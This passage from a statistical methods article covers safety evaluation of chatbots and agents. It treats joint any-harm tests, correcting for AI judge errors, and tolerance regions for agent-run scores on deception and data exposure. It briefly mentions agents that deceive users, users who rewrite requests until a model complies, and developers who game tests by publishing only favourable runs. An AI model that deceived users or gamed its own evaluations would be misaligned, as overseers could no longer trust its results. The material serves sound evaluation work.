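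If the overall limit were 3% instead, the category totals would be enough. At most 20 responses can have failed, and even 20 give a bound of 2.9%. Adding up four category bounds with a Bonferroni split gives 5.1%. An evaluator who has lost the response-level records but knows that all the totals come from the same responses should therefore add up the failures rather than the bounds.

To pass the test for the 1.5% limit, a model can fail in at most eight of 1,000 responses, however many harms the judge checks for. But checking for more harms can only raise the count, so a model has to be safer to pass. A model that fails on each of four harms in 0.25% of responses, never on two at once, passes all four category tests more than 99% of the time. Its any-harm rate is 1%, which is also below the limit, yet it passes the joint test only about a third of the time. The evaluator would need more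 than 4,000 responses to clear such a model nine times out of ten.

With counts this small, the choice of formula can change the verdict. The usual normal approximation puts the bound for nine failures at 1.4%, which would clear the model, while the exact binomial bound is 1.6%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show by simulation that intervals based on the normal approximation are too narrow for small tests. With no failures, such an interval shrinks to a single point at zero. They prefer the Wilson interval to the exact one, which they consider too wide. Neither interval would clear the model here at nine failures, and the exact bound is wider because it keeps false clearances to 5% at most.

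### Failures that come in clusters

If the 1,000 responses come from 100 templates with ten prompts each, they may provide only as much information as far fewer independent responses. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured this effect on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for the grouping of questions by passage made the standard error about three times as large, so the questions provided only about as much information as 1,000 independent ones.

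The usual remedy is clustered resampling, which the software library *evalci* (2026) provides. It draws 100 templates at random with replacement from the 100 in the test, so some templates appear several times and others not at all. It keeps all ten responses from each template drawn, with their scores on every harm, and calculates the any-harm rate. It repeats this thousands of times and takes the 95th percentile of the results as the upper bound. Keeping each response's scores together preserves the overlap between harms.

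Suppose eight of the 1,000 responses fail. If they come from eight different templates, clustered resampling gives a bound of 1.3%. If all eight come from the same template, the bound is 2.4%, because about 8% of the resamples contain that template three times or more. With a limit of 1.5%, eight failures would pass only in the first case.

Hu and colleagues used the same method on their public dataset. They resampled the prompts and kept all six models' answers to each.

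Resampling is least reliable when failures are rare. If the test contains no failures, every resample is clean and the bound is zero. It is safer to count the templates with at least one failure. When all templates have the same number of prompts, the any-harm rate can't exceed the share of templates with a failure, so an exact binomial bound on that share also covers the any-harm rate. With one failing template in 100, this bound is 4.7%, twice what resampling gave. With no failing templates, it is 3.0%. To support a limit of 1.5% this way, the evaluator needs 199 clean templates, however many prompts each contains.

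### Several answers to the same prompt

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. In *The Instability of Safety* (2026, first posted in December 2025), Larsen measured how often this happens. He gave 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each. The 20 runs covered every combination of five random seeds, which determine the random choices, and four temperatures, which set the amount of randomness. Another model labeled each response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance.

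Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts received more than one label over the 20 runs. At temperature 0, where the model should always choose the most likely word, 5% to 12% of prompts still did, compared with 13% to 24% at temperature 1. Many of these changes were between refusal and partial help. When Larsen counted partial help as a refusal, the average share of prompts with changing labels fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. The judge also caused some changes. At temperature 0, one model had 81 prompts with mixed labels, and for nine of them all five responses were identical. The models have 7 to 12 billion parameters, and Larsen leaves open whether larger ones are equally unstable.

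For one of the models, the label from a single run matched the majority label of all 20 runs on 92.5% of prompts. Larsen therefore recommends at least three runs per prompt. That makes sense for finding out how a model usually responds to a prompt, but users receive individual answers. One request for copyrighted text got two refusals, eleven partial answers and seven full ones. Its majority label is partial help, although the model fully complied 35% of the time. A test that used only majority labels could miss every failure that happens less than half the time.

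For the any-harm rate, one answer per prompt is enough to get an unbiased estimate, and it is also the best use of a fixed budget. Miller splits the variance of an average score into a part from the choice of prompts and a part from the randomness of the answers. With n prompts and K answers to each,

variance = (V + W/K) / n

where V is the variance between prompts and W is the average variance between answers to the same prompt. If the evaluator can afford B answers in total, then n = B/K and the variance is (KV + W)/B, which is smallest when K is 1. A thousand prompts answered once therefore tell the evaluator more than a hundred answered ten times. Repeats are useful when good prompts are scarce, but then each prompt is a cluster.

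If the requirement covers persistent attackers, the unit should be a whole series of attempts rather than a single response, and the series should count as a failure if any attempt succeeds. Larsen looked at the 454 combinations of prompt and model that produced full compliance at least once, and found that the median expected number of attempts before the first success was two.

Miller advises against testing at temperature 0 to get steadier results unless the model will also run at that temperature, because the setting changes the behaviour the test is meant to measure. In Larsen's data, labels changed most at temperature 1, but full compliance was also rarest there, so steadier results do not necessarily indicate a safer model.

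### When the test prompts differ from real use

If a test contains a larger share of risky prompts than ordinary use does, reweighting can correct the raw count. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing site Pinterest does this every day to estimate what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. The system is more likely to pick content that a model rates as risky. It then weights each item by its number of views divided by its chance of being picked, so that risky items aren't overcounted.

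Suppose the four harms in the 1,000-response example never overlapped, so that 20 responses failed. Suppose also that half the prompts were ordinary and half deliberately risky, and that 1 of the 500 ordinary prompts and 19 of the 500 risky ones led to a failure. If risky prompts make up 2% of real use, the estimated any-harm rate is

0.98 × 0.2% + 0.02 × 3.8% ≈ 0.27%

The raw rate was 2%. For an upper bound, the evaluator can calculate a 97.5% bound for each group, 1.1% and 5.9%, and weight these in the same way. The result is 1.2%, so the model now meets the 1.5% limit that it missed before. If risky prompts are 20% of real use, the bound is 2.1% and the model fails again. The model passes only if risky prompts are less than about 8% of real use, and the evaluator has to get that share from usage data because the test doesn't measure it.

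Reweighting also reduces the effective sample size. Dobi and colleagues monitor this with a standard formula, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. In the example with 2% risky prompts, the formula gives about 520 instead of 1,000, because the 500 risky responses get very little weight.

Reweighting can't make up for ordinary prompts that the test doesn't contain. In Hu and colleagues' main dataset, 109 of the 854 harmful prompts led to harmful responses (12.8%), and so did 32 of the 396 safe ones (8.1%). If harmful prompts were only 1% of real use, reweighting would still give an any-harm rate of about 8.1%. But annotators wrote the safe prompts too, and one of them describes the thumbscrew as an instrument of torture. Prompts like these are probably much more likely to produce violent detail than what people usually ask a chatbot.

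Sampling real conversations avoids this problem. Developers have their own logs, and outsiders can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users of older ChatGPT models agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues used both to forecast the failure rates of later models. The forecasts for each category were wrong by an average factor of 1.75 with recent private conversations and 2.44 with WildChat. Errors of that size matter more than sampling error in a large test. If a WildChat estimate of 0.8% is too low by a factor of 2.44, the true rate is nearly 2%.

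### False alarms and missed harms

A judge's false alarms also add up when a single harm is enough to fail a response. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses on each of ten harms, it flags up to 10% of harmless responses. As with real failures, the total is lower if the mistakes overlap. In the 1,000-response example, even a judge with a false-alarm rate of 0.25% per harm could wrongly flag about ten responses. A model that gave no harmful responses would then fail the joint test about two times in three.

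Real judges can raise far more false alarms than that. The GPT-5 grader that Hu and colleagues tested wrongly flagged 9.7% of nonviolent responses for violence. Its false-alarm rates for the four harms add up to 19%, well above the true any-harm rate of 11.3%.

Proving that a judge rarely raises false alarms takes many harmless examples. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial safety filter, found no false alarms in some categories, each tested on 115 to 118 harmless English texts. That result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of 3.2%, at which only about one flag in five would be correct when harm is rare. The zero-failure formula requires 2,995 harmless texts without a false alarm to show that the rate is below 0.1%. Even a rate of 0.1% may be too high. Dobi and colleagues point out that if 0.1% of content breaks a rule and the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of all flags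 are wrong.

If the evaluator knows how often the judge makes mistakes, they can correct the rate. Let r be the share of harmful responses that the judge flags, f the share of harmless responses that it flags, and θ the true any-harm rate. The judge then flags a share rθ + f(1 − θ) of all responses, and solving for θ gives

θ = (share flagged − f) / (r − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which two epidemiologists published in 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt it to AI judges and add a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty about the judge. Leaving out some small-sample adjustments, the standard error is

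√[ a(1 − a)/n + (1 − θ)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² r(1 − r)/m₁ ] / (r − f)

where a is the share flagged among n test responses, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful responses that people labeled to check the judge.

Suppose a judge flags 40 of 1,000 responses. In a separate check, it flagged 15 of 500 harmless responses (3%) and 90 of 100 harmful ones (90%). The corrected any-harm rate is (4% − 3%)/(90% − 3%), or about 1.1%, with an upper bound of roughly 3%. Testing an unlimited number of responses would lower that bound only to about 2.6%, because the false-alarm rate would still be estimated from 500 harmless examples. When harm is rare, nearly all the labeling effort should go into harmless responses, because the variance term for harmful ones is multiplied by the square of the any-harm rate.

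Missed harms, though, lead to false clearances. If the judge in this example caught only half of the harmful responses, the same 40 flags would mean a true rate of 2.1%. Hu and colleagues' grader missed just over half of all harms.

The simplest way to check a joint count is to check the joint verdict directly. People and the judge both decide whether each response in the check is harmful in any way, and the evaluator calculates one r and one f from the results. These rates already reflect how the judge's mistakes on different harms overlap. A harmful response also counts as correctly flagged when the judge names the wrong harm, which is right for the any-harm claim but wrong for the each-category claim.

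The correction assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rates in the check and in the test. That is doubtful if the check contains other kinds of responses, so Dobi and colleagues draw their checking sample in the same way as the main one. The formula also becomes unstable when r and f are close, because it then divides by a number near zero (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026). *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within the boundaries of a task, counts the violations that a program can verify, uses a judge only for the remaining runs, and reports the corrected rate as a secondary result.

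When only a few responses are flagged, say 40, people can read them all and remove the false alarms without any formula. To find out what the judge missed, they would also have to read a random sample of the unflagged responses. They would need to read 598 without finding a harmful one to show that fewer than 0.5% are harmful.

### Mild and grave harms

A joint count gives an insult the same weight as detailed suicide instructions. Two models with eight failing responses each get the same result, even if one was only rude and the other gave advice that could kill someone. Mild failures are usually more common, so an overall limit high enough to allow for them may also allow far too many serious ones.

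The evaluator can keep the joint count and add a stricter limit for grave harms. Because the model must pass both tests, neither needs a multiplicity correction. The evaluator can also count at several levels of severity. This is possible with the human labels for Hu and colleagues' 1,250 responses, and each row below covers all four harms.

| What counts as a failure | Failing responses | Rate | 95% upper bound |
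|---|---|---|---|
| Any harmful content | 141 | 11.3% | 12.9% |
| Medium or high severity | 46 | 3.7% | 4.7% |
| High severity only | 7 | 0.6% | 1.0% |

Each row is a joint sign test with a different definition of failure. An evaluator could set limits of 15%, 5% and 0.5%, for example, and this sample would support the first two but not the third.

A weighted score, in which a grave failure counts as, say, 100 mild ones, would also account for severity, but unlike separate limits, it would let a developer offset a grave failure by removing 100 mild ones. The binomial bound would no longer apply, because responses would not be scored simply as pass or fail.

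Limits on grave harms depend on judging severity correctly, which is harder than noticing harm. The basic version of Hu and colleagues' GPT-5 grader gave none of the seven high-severity responses the highest rating in the right category. With this grader, a model that exceeded a limit on grave harms could have passed.

Strict limits also require many test responses. The sample size depends on the strictest limit, however many harms are counted, and a 0.1% limit for grave harms requires 2,995 responses with no grave failures. Testing mainly risky prompts could reduce that number. If grave failures happened only on risky prompts, and those were 2% of real use, a 0.1% limit overall would allow a 5% failure rate on risky prompts, and 59 clean responses to them would be enough. In Hu and colleagues' data, all seven high-severity responses came from harmful prompts. But seven cases are too few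 to rule out grave failures on ordinary prompts, and since those are 98% of use in this example, a failure rate of just over 0.1% on them would be enough to exceed the overall limit.

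## Can multivariate tolerance regions be used on harm scores?

The joint sign test needs a limit for every harm before testing starts, and some scores have no agreed limit. Suppose a monitoring program scores the record of each AI agent run from 0 to 100 on two risks, deception and exposing private data. An evaluator may not know whether a score of 40 is acceptable, but can still use a tolerance region to find out how high the scores go in nearly all runs. Pál and Makai recommended tolerance regions alongside the sign test in 2002, but later came to prefer the sign test.

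Tolerance regions suit continuous harm scores. If the scores are pass or fail, or if limits already exist, the joint sign test serves the same purpose with fewer units.

### The limit for one score

The statistician Samuel Wilks solved the problem for one score in the early 1940s. The evaluator draws N runs at random and takes the highest score as the tolerance limit. (Unlike the limits in a safety requirement, which someone fixes before the test, a tolerance limit comes from the results.) For a limit meant to contain a share γ of all runs, the limit is too low only if all N runs happened to score below the value that this share stays under. The chance of that is γ^N, so

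confidence = 1 − γ^N

This is the zero-failure formula again, so 59 runs are enough for the 95/95 standard. The same 59 runs also support a share of 98% with 70% confidence. Pál and Makai criticize the method for not giving a unique answer, but an evaluator can deal with this by choosing the share and the confidence level before the test.

The formula works for any continuous distribution of scores. Holcombe (2025), in *The Building Blocks of Classical Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing Procedures*, explains why using "blocks", which John Tukey named in 1947. Blocks are the N + 1 intervals into which the N scores divide the number line, and one more run is equally likely to land in any of them. The share of all runs that belongs to a block varies from sample to sample, with a distribution that depends only on N. Setting the limit at the highest score cuts off the top block, and setting it at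 the second-highest cuts off the top two. *Sample Size Determination Under Selection Bias* (2026) restates Wilks's result as saying that, after k blocks are removed, the share of runs in the remaining blocks follows a beta distribution with parameters N + 1 − k and k.

### Two or more scores

Abraham Wald extended the method in 1943 by cutting off blocks along one score after another. Here are ten invented agent runs.

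| Run | Deception | Data exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 30 |
| 2 | 45 | 22 |
| 3 | 8 | 15 |
| 4 | 71 | 64 |
| 5 | 23 | 41 |
| 6 | 34 | 9 |
| 7 | 17 | 58 |
| 8 | 52 | 37 |
| 9 | 5 | 26 |
| 10 | 29 | 48 |

The evaluator has decided in advance to start with deception. The highest deception score is 71, in run 4, so 71 becomes the first tolerance limit. The evaluator then removes run 4 and finds the highest data-exposure score among the other nine runs, which is 58, in run 7. The region consists of all runs that score at most 71 on deception and at most 58 on data exposure, which excludes run 4.

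Removing run 4 may look wasteful, but Pál and Makai explain that if the evaluator simply took the highest value of each score, the exact confidence would depend on how the scores vary together, which nobody knows. With the removal, each score costs exactly one block. For k scores and N runs,

confidence = 1 − Σⱼ C(N, j) (1 − γ)ʲ γᴺ⁻ʲ, with j running from 0 to k − 1

where C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j runs out of N. For two scores this becomes 1 − γ^N − N(1 − γ)γ^(N−1). With only ten runs, the confidence that the region contains 95% of all runs is 8.6%. At 95% confidence, ten runs support a share of only 61%.

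The next table gives the number of runs needed for 95% confidence.

| Number of scores | Runs for a region with 95% of use | Runs for a region with 99.99% of use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | about 30,000 |
| 2 | 93 | about 47,000 |
| 3 | 124 | about 63,000 |
| 4 | 153 | about 78,000 |
| 5 | 181 | about 92,000 |
| 6 | 208 | about 105,000 |
| 7 | 234 | about 118,000 |

Pál and Makai's table has 58, 180 and 207 where this one has 59, 181 and 208, because they rounded each solution to the nearest whole number, which in these three cases meant rounding down. Their numbers give a confidence of about 94.9%, which falls short of the 95% standard, though the difference hardly matters in practice.

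### Why more scores need more runs

The first row of the table applies to the joint sign test however many harms there are, because the test's limits are fixed. A tolerance region has to estimate a limit for each score from the data, and each estimate uses up one block. The formula for k scores is the same as for a joint sign test that allows k − 1 failures, so a joint sign test with a 5% limit and one allowed failure also takes 93 units.

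If fixed limits exist, the sign test is the better choice even with the same number of runs. Suppose the limits are 75 for deception and 60 for data exposure. The region from the ten runs, with edges at 71 and 58, lies within them even though run 4 crosses the data-exposure limit with a score of 64. A two-score region can lie within fixed limits only if at most one run crosses them, so any 93 runs that pass by this method also pass a joint sign test that allows one failure. The reverse isn't true, because if run 7 were the only one to cross the data-exposure limit, the region would extend past the limit but the sign test would still count only one failure.

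If an evaluator can put the scores on a common scale, 59 runs are enough for any number of scores. The evaluator keeps only the highest score from each run, much as Mendizábal Sanz keeps only the largest ratio, and applies Wilks's method to that single number. In the example the highest is 71, so the region contains all runs that score at most 71 on both harms. *A Unified Comparative Study with Generalized Conformity Scores for Multi-Output Conformal Regression* (2025) describes prediction regions built in the same way. However, someone must decide beforehand that, say, 50 on deception is as serious as 50 on data exposure. This is a judgement about harm, though an easier one than deciding which scores are acceptable.

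### The order of the scores

If the evaluator in the example had started with data exposure, run 4 would have set that limit at 64. The highest deception score among the other runs is 52, so the limits would have been 52 for deception and 64 for data exposure, instead of 71 and 58. Both regions have the same confidence. Pál and Makai's method allows any order, and they note that nobody had proved their procedure to be the only possible one.

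Holcombe warns that the evaluator must settle the order before seeing the data, because the formula may no longer hold if someone picks an order for its favourable result. Seven scores have 5,040 possible orders, so the temptation would be considerable. The evaluator also cannot combine the lower limit from each order, 52 and 58, into a smaller region while counting only two cuts. A plan to cut deception twice and data exposure once would have produced that region here, but three cuts require 124 runs for the 95/95 standard.

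The evaluator can avoid the choice by publishing the highest value of each score, 71 and 64, without removing any run. This region contains both of the others, so the confidence is at least what the formula gives, however the scores are related. The region is slightly larger than necessary, but that seems a minor drawback given that the result doesn't depend on the order.

### Pass-or-fail scores and coarse grades

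The theory assumes continuous scores, so that no two runs tie, but most harm scores are not continuous. Suppose a judge marks each of 93 responses pass or fail on self-harm advice and on hate, and one response fails, on self-harm advice only. If the evaluator starts with self-harm advice, the highest value in the sample is "fail", so the region puts no restriction on self-harm advice. It supports only the claim that at least 95% of responses pass on hate. If the evaluator starts with hate, all 93 responses tie, and the result depends on which of them the evaluator removes. The joint sign test with one failure allowed supports a joint pass rate of 95% on the same data.

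Ties don't necessarily invalidate the formula. Pál and Makai note that it also holds for a distribution with a finite number of jumps, and an evaluator can decide in advance how to break ties. But ties make the region too coarse to be informative.

More severity grades help only a little. In the chatbot data from Hu and colleagues, each of 1,250 responses can be given its worst severity level across the four harms. Seven responses were high, 39 medium, 95 low and the rest safe. If the limit is the highest grade in the sample, the region contains every response the models could give. But the sample is large enough to set a lower limit. For the 95/95 standard, the evaluator can use the 50th-worst response, which is of low severity, so at least 95% of responses are no worse than low. The joint sign test had already shown this, with an upper bound of 4.7% for medium or high severity. When there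 are only a few possible grades, the evaluator may as well run a sign test at each one.

A mistake by the monitoring program can have the same effect as a coarse scale. If it misreads one harmless run and gives it a deception score of 100, that score becomes the limit. The evaluator can protect against one such mistake per score by deciding beforehand to use the second-highest value each time. For two scores, this makes four cuts and requires 153 runs instead of 93.

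### A second sample gives different limits

Pál and Makai's main objection to tolerance limits is that they are not repeatable. In their 2013 paper, they drew 59 values from a distribution with a long upper tail, in which 95% of values are below 27.7. The highest value in the first sample was about 45. When they repeated the draw 1,000 times, the highest values ranged from 22 to 132, and 234 of them were above 45.

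A second sample has an even chance of exceeding the first one's maximum, because both maxima come from the same distribution. Pál and Makai also give the general rule that the chance of at least k of n later maxima exceeding the first is 1 − k/(n + 1). Every count from 0 to 1,000 was therefore equally likely in their experiment, so the count of 234 has no special significance.

About 940 of the 1,000 maxima were above 27.7, close to the 952 expected from Wilks's formula, so the limits worked as intended. The objection therefore applies to readers who mistake a tolerance limit for the highest possible score. If a developer publishes the highest deception score from 59 runs and a government institute repeats the test, the institute's highest score will be higher half the time, even if neither made an error.

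The sign test has a similar weakness. In Pál and Makai's distribution, about 0.9% of values exceed 40. If 40 is a fixed limit, all 59 values in a sample fall below it about 60% of the time, so two evaluators who each draw 59 values would reach opposite verdicts in 48% of cases. This holds whether they count failures or look at the maximum, because the two rules are the same when no failures are allowed. With 234 values and six failures allowed, both evaluators would clear the system 99% of the time. Repeatability depends on using a larger sample and not letting a single extreme value decide the result.

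A developer could also use random variation to cheat, by repeating the 59-run test and publishing only the lowest maximum. Running the test ten times in this way raises the chance of publishing a limit that is too low from 5% to 39%. To prevent this, the developer could register the test in advance or pool all the runs.

### What random runs leave out

A tolerance region may contain 95% of runs without giving the evaluator any information about the other 5%. In Pál and Makai's imaginary device, where 1% of the states are unsafe, 59 random draws included no unsafe state in 55 of 100 trials. With 90 draws, this still happened in 45 trials.

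They also gave the unsafe states different levels of risk, from 0.08 to 0.5, with only one state at 0.5. With 458 draws they nearly always found an unsafe state, but they found the worst one in only 27 of 100 trials, and even that was more than the roughly 17 expected. A sample large enough to reveal a problem can therefore still lead evaluators to badly underestimate how serious it can get. This limitation is important for harm scores because the most serious failures may also be the rarest.

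Requiring the region to contain a larger share of runs helps, but the number of test runs needed rises quickly. If an agent makes a million runs a day, a region that contains 95% of them can leave out 50,000. A region that contains 99.99% can leave out at most 100, but establishing it takes about 30,000 clean runs if the limits are fixed, and about 118,000 runs if the region has seven estimated limits.

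No share of runs covered by a tolerance region is high enough to protect against someone looking for the exceptions, because the formulas assume that runs arise at random, whereas an attacker chooses inputs that are likely to cause harm. Roy, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Search Shows That Random-Device Testing Underestimates Worst-Case Error*, measured how much difference this can make in an engineering problem. They studied neural operators, neural networks that learn to solve physics equations, and simulated the optical hardware that performs part of the calculation. Real hardware never matches its design exactly, so they gave 32 properties, such as the alignment of a lens, a range of permitted values. A device is one combination of values within those ranges.

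For each of 120 trained models, the team compared 1,000 random devices with one found by searching for large errors. In all 120 models, the searched device had a larger error than every random one, by a factor of 1.06 to 2.71. The search used more evaluations, about 16,000 per model, but the searched device still had the largest error in all 24 models where the team gave random sampling the same number. For four models, the team tried 100,000 random devices, and none had an error as large as the searched one.

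Thirty-nine of the models, including some with a more detailed simulation of the hardware, predicted conditions in a heat exchanger. For these, Roy and colleagues also calculated Wilks's 95/95 limit (the largest error among 59 random devices) for average pressure and flow speed, two quantities that engineers use. In all 39 models, a search aimed at each quantity found a device whose error exceeded the limit. In 11 of them, the pressure error was below 1% for all 1,000 random devices but above 1% for the device found by the search.

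This is consistent with Wilks's method, because a 95/95 limit isn't meant to cover the worst device. In five other models, the limit was between 4.5% and 4.9%, while devices found by search had errors of 6.4% to 6.9%. Between 0.1% and 0.8% of random devices in those models also exceeded 5%, which a 95/95 limit allows. Roy and colleagues recommend random testing to estimate how often errors exceed a threshold, and search to find how large they can get. Search gives only a lower bound on the worst case. The guaranteed upper bound the team calculated over the full range of devices was hundreds of millions of times larger than the worst error they had found.

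The sizes of these gaps don't apply to chatbots or agents, which don't have the 32 adjustable properties. But a user who keeps rewriting a request until the model complies is also running a targeted search. Neither a tolerance region nor a joint sign test based on ordinary conversations can cover what that user will find. Red-teaming can find such failures, but it doesn't show how common they are in ordinary use.

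### Newer methods

Wilks's limits can be wider than necessary because they must equal observed scores. *Mean-Tilted Intervals* (2026) compares them with newer alternatives on eight simulated distributions. With 50 units and a required share of 90% of the distribution, Wilks's intervals contained that share in 95.6% to 97.7% of trials, close to the 95% target. In several other settings, they contained the required share in at least 99.9% of trials, so shorter intervals would have been enough. The comparison leaves out the smallest samples, for which no two-sided interval can reach 95% confidence without assumptions about the distribution.

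*Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (Pourmohamad, Richardson and Sansó, 2026) presents a method that estimates a range of plausible values for the score that, for example, 95% of units stay below. The method then resamples the data many times and adjusts the width of this range until the resulting intervals cover that share of units as often as intended. In simulations, these intervals were often shorter than Wilks's. In one example with a lower and an upper end, intervals built separately for each end contained only 81% of the plausible pairs of values, while a joint interval contained the intended 90%. Treating two related quantities separately can therefore give too little protection even with one score. The method handles only one score at a time, and resampling can't reveal kinds of failure that are missing from the original sample.

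*Multivariate spacings based on data depth* (2008) removes the need to choose an order when there are several scores. It uses data depth, which measures how central a unit is among all the others. The region keeps the most central units, so its shape follows the data instead of being a box. This works well for quality control, where a value can be too high or too low. But a run with unusually low scores on every harm is also far from the centre, so the region could exclude some of the safest runs and use up part of the permitted 5% on them.

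Other new methods provide a weaker guarantee. *Model-Free Kernel Conformal Depth Measures Algorithm for Uncertainty Quantification in Regression Models* (2025) distinguishes regions that contain a required share of the population with stated confidence from regions that contain it only on average over many samples. For one score, the highest of 19 values is above 95% of the population on average. But the confidence that the highest value in a particular sample of 19 is above at least 95% of the population is only 62%. With 59 values, that confidence rises to 95%. An evaluator with one sample and one release decision should check which guarantee a method provides.

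### Where a region is still useful

Tolerance regions are most useful for continuous measurements that have no agreed limit. Besides risk scores, an evaluator might record how much money an agent spent, how much data it sent to outside servers and how long it worked without asking for approval. Programs can measure these directly, so ties are rare and no judge has to interpret the run.

Evaluators can use a tolerance region to decide which runs people should review. Suppose an evaluator computes a region for two such measurements from 93 independent runs on typical tasks, and reviewers then read every later run that falls outside it. On average, about 2% of similar runs will fall outside, and the evaluator can be 95% confident that the true share is below 5%, which helps in planning how many reviewers are needed. The guarantee no longer holds if the tasks change, and it is weaker if many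 of the 93 runs came from variations of the same task.

A tolerance region doesn't clear the agent, because its limits come from the agent's own behaviour. An agent that often deceives its users will get a high limit for deception. Someone still has to decide whether the limits are acceptable. The evaluator can use the region to start that discussion, agree on fixed limits, and then apply the joint sign test to new runs. The runs must be new because the test needs limits fixed in advance, and these limits were chosen after looking at the first 93 runs.

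The blocks behind a tolerance region can also help compare two models. Holcombe divides the space of possible scores into blocks with one sample and counts how many units from a second sample fall into each. If both samples come from the same population, the probabilities of the counts are known for any number of scores. Unusual counts are therefore evidence that the two models behave differently.

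## When does a joint test find a decline that category tests miss?

An evaluator supports a no-decline claim by comparing a new model with an old one. A joint test helps most when the new model is slightly worse on many harms at once. The rise in each category may then be too small to distinguish from chance, even though the total rise is large enough to detect.

### Ten small rises

Suppose a developer tests both models on ten harm categories, giving each model 500 prompts per category. The old model fails on 2% of prompts in every category and the new one on 3%. In a single category, the old model fails about 10 times and the new one about 15, a gap that chance alone often produces. Over all ten categories, the old model fails about 100 times and the new one about 150.

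The usual test divides the observed change by its standard error, which for one category is

√[(0.02 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.97) / 500] ≈ 0.99 percentage points

The true rise of one point is therefore about 1.01 standard errors. A one-sided test at the 5% level detects a rise if the observed change exceeds 1.645 standard errors, which happens 26% of the time. Pooling the ten categories divides the standard error of the average change by √10, so the rise becomes 3.2 standard errors and the test detects it 94% of the time.

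If the developer instead runs ten separate tests at the 5% level, at least one of them detects a rise 95% of the time. But when nothing has changed, at least one gives a false alarm 40% of the time. A Bonferroni correction reduces that to about 5% by testing each category at the 0.5% level, where the threshold is 2.58 standard errors. Each test then detects a rise in its category only 6% of the time, and all ten tests miss the rises 54% of the time.

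These figures assume that all results are independent and that the changes follow a normal distribution. The normal distribution is a rough approximation with so few failures, and Fisher's exact test would detect the rise in one category only about 20% of the time. Giving both models the same prompts usually helps, because the developer can then use McNemar's test, which counts only the prompts where the two models' results differ. In the best case, the new model fails wherever the old one did and on another 1% of prompts. An exact version of this test would then detect the rise in one category 56% of the time.

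The 94% figure requires 5,000 responses from each model. Suppose the developer saves effort by scoring the same 500 responses on all ten harms, and the scores for any two harms have a correlation of 0.3. The expected totals are still 100 and 150, but the failures now fall on fewer responses. This overlap lowers each model's any-harm rate, but it also makes the variance of the total 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times as large. The rise is then only 1.67 standard errors, and the pooled test detects it about 51% of the time. The ten Bonferroni tests also get worse, and about 65% of the time all ten miss the decline.

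### Whom a correction protects

Multiplicity corrections are common in drug trials. Eglovitch (2022), in *FDA finalizes multiple endpoints guidance*, quotes the FDA's warning that testing more endpoints without adjustment increases the risk of "false conclusions about a drug's effects". A significant result in these trials usually counts in the drug's favour, so the correction protects patients from a false claim of benefit.

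When a developer tests for a decline, the null hypothesis is "no decline" and a significant result counts against the new model. A multiplicity correction therefore makes false alarms less likely and false clearances more likely. If the developer in the example releases the model whenever no test is significant, the correction raises the chance of a false clearance from 5% to 54%.

Evaluation software can make this mistake easy. *evalci* compares every pair of models and applies either Holm's correction or one that limits the expected share of discoveries that are false. Holm's method compares the smallest of ten p-values with 0.5%, the next with 5%/9 and so on, stopping at the first that is too large. Such corrections are appropriate for claiming that one model is better than another. But a table with no significant declines after Holm's correction is weak evidence that a model is as safe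 as its predecessor.

More data can reduce both kinds of error. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 3% in one category, the developer needs about 3,000 prompts per model in that category, or 5,700 with the Bonferroni correction for ten categories.

### Hotelling's T²

Harold Hotelling published the best-known joint test of several averages in 1931. It measures how unusual a set of changes is, taking into account how strongly their random errors correlate. For two harms, let d₁ and d₂ be the changes divided by their standard errors, and r the correlation between their errors. Then

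T² = (d₁² − 2r d₁d₂ + d₂²) / (1 − r²)

In a large sample, a value above 6.0 is significant at the 5% level. The table uses a correlation of 0.9 and gives a rise in failures a positive sign.

| Change on harm 1 | Change on harm 2 | T² | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1.5 | −1.5 | 45 | yes |
| +1.5 | +1.5 | 2.4 | no |
| +2 | +2 | 4.2 | no |
| −4 | −4 | 16.8 | yes |

Each change in the first two rows is equally ordinary on its own. With a correlation of 0.9, however, random errors usually push both harms in the same direction. The difference between the two changes therefore has a variance of only 2 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.2, which makes a difference of 3 extreme (3²/0.2 = 45), whereas their sum has a variance of 3.8, which makes a sum of 3 unremarkable (3²/3.8 = 2.4).

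The T² test does not distinguish a change for the worse from a change for the better. In the last row, both harms have become much rarer, and T² is highly significant. In the third row, both have become more common, and each change would be significant in its own one-sided test, but T² does not reach the threshold. A developer who cleared models whenever T² was not significant would miss a decline that the category tests find.

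T² is more useful for deciding what to investigate. A result like the first row suggests that the new model treats two closely related harms differently, which is worth looking into even if the average failure rate is the same. The correlation has to come from responses scored on both harms. With separate prompt sets it is zero, and T² is the sum of the squared changes.

### Tests that look only for a rise

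The pooled test from the ten-category example is directional. It adds up the changes and finds a decline only if the total is large and positive, so falls in some categories cancel out rises in others. Another option is to test the largest rise among the ten categories, using a permutation test to estimate how large it could be by chance.

For this test, both models answer the same prompts, and a judge scores every response on all ten harms. If the models are equally safe in every respect, it makes no difference which response came from which model. So for each prompt, the developer swaps the two responses with a probability of one half, keeping each response's ten scores together. The developer then recalculates the ten changes, divides each by its standard error, and records the largest result. After several thousand repetitions, the p-value is the share in which this result was at least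 as large as in the original data.

Moving all ten scores together preserves the correlations between harms. The sign-flip test in OpenAI's forecasting study did not preserve them because it flipped each category separately. If many prompts come from one template, the developer should swap all of that template's prompts together.

The next table compares how often four tests detect a decline, using the same approximations as before. The last column is for uncorrelated harms.

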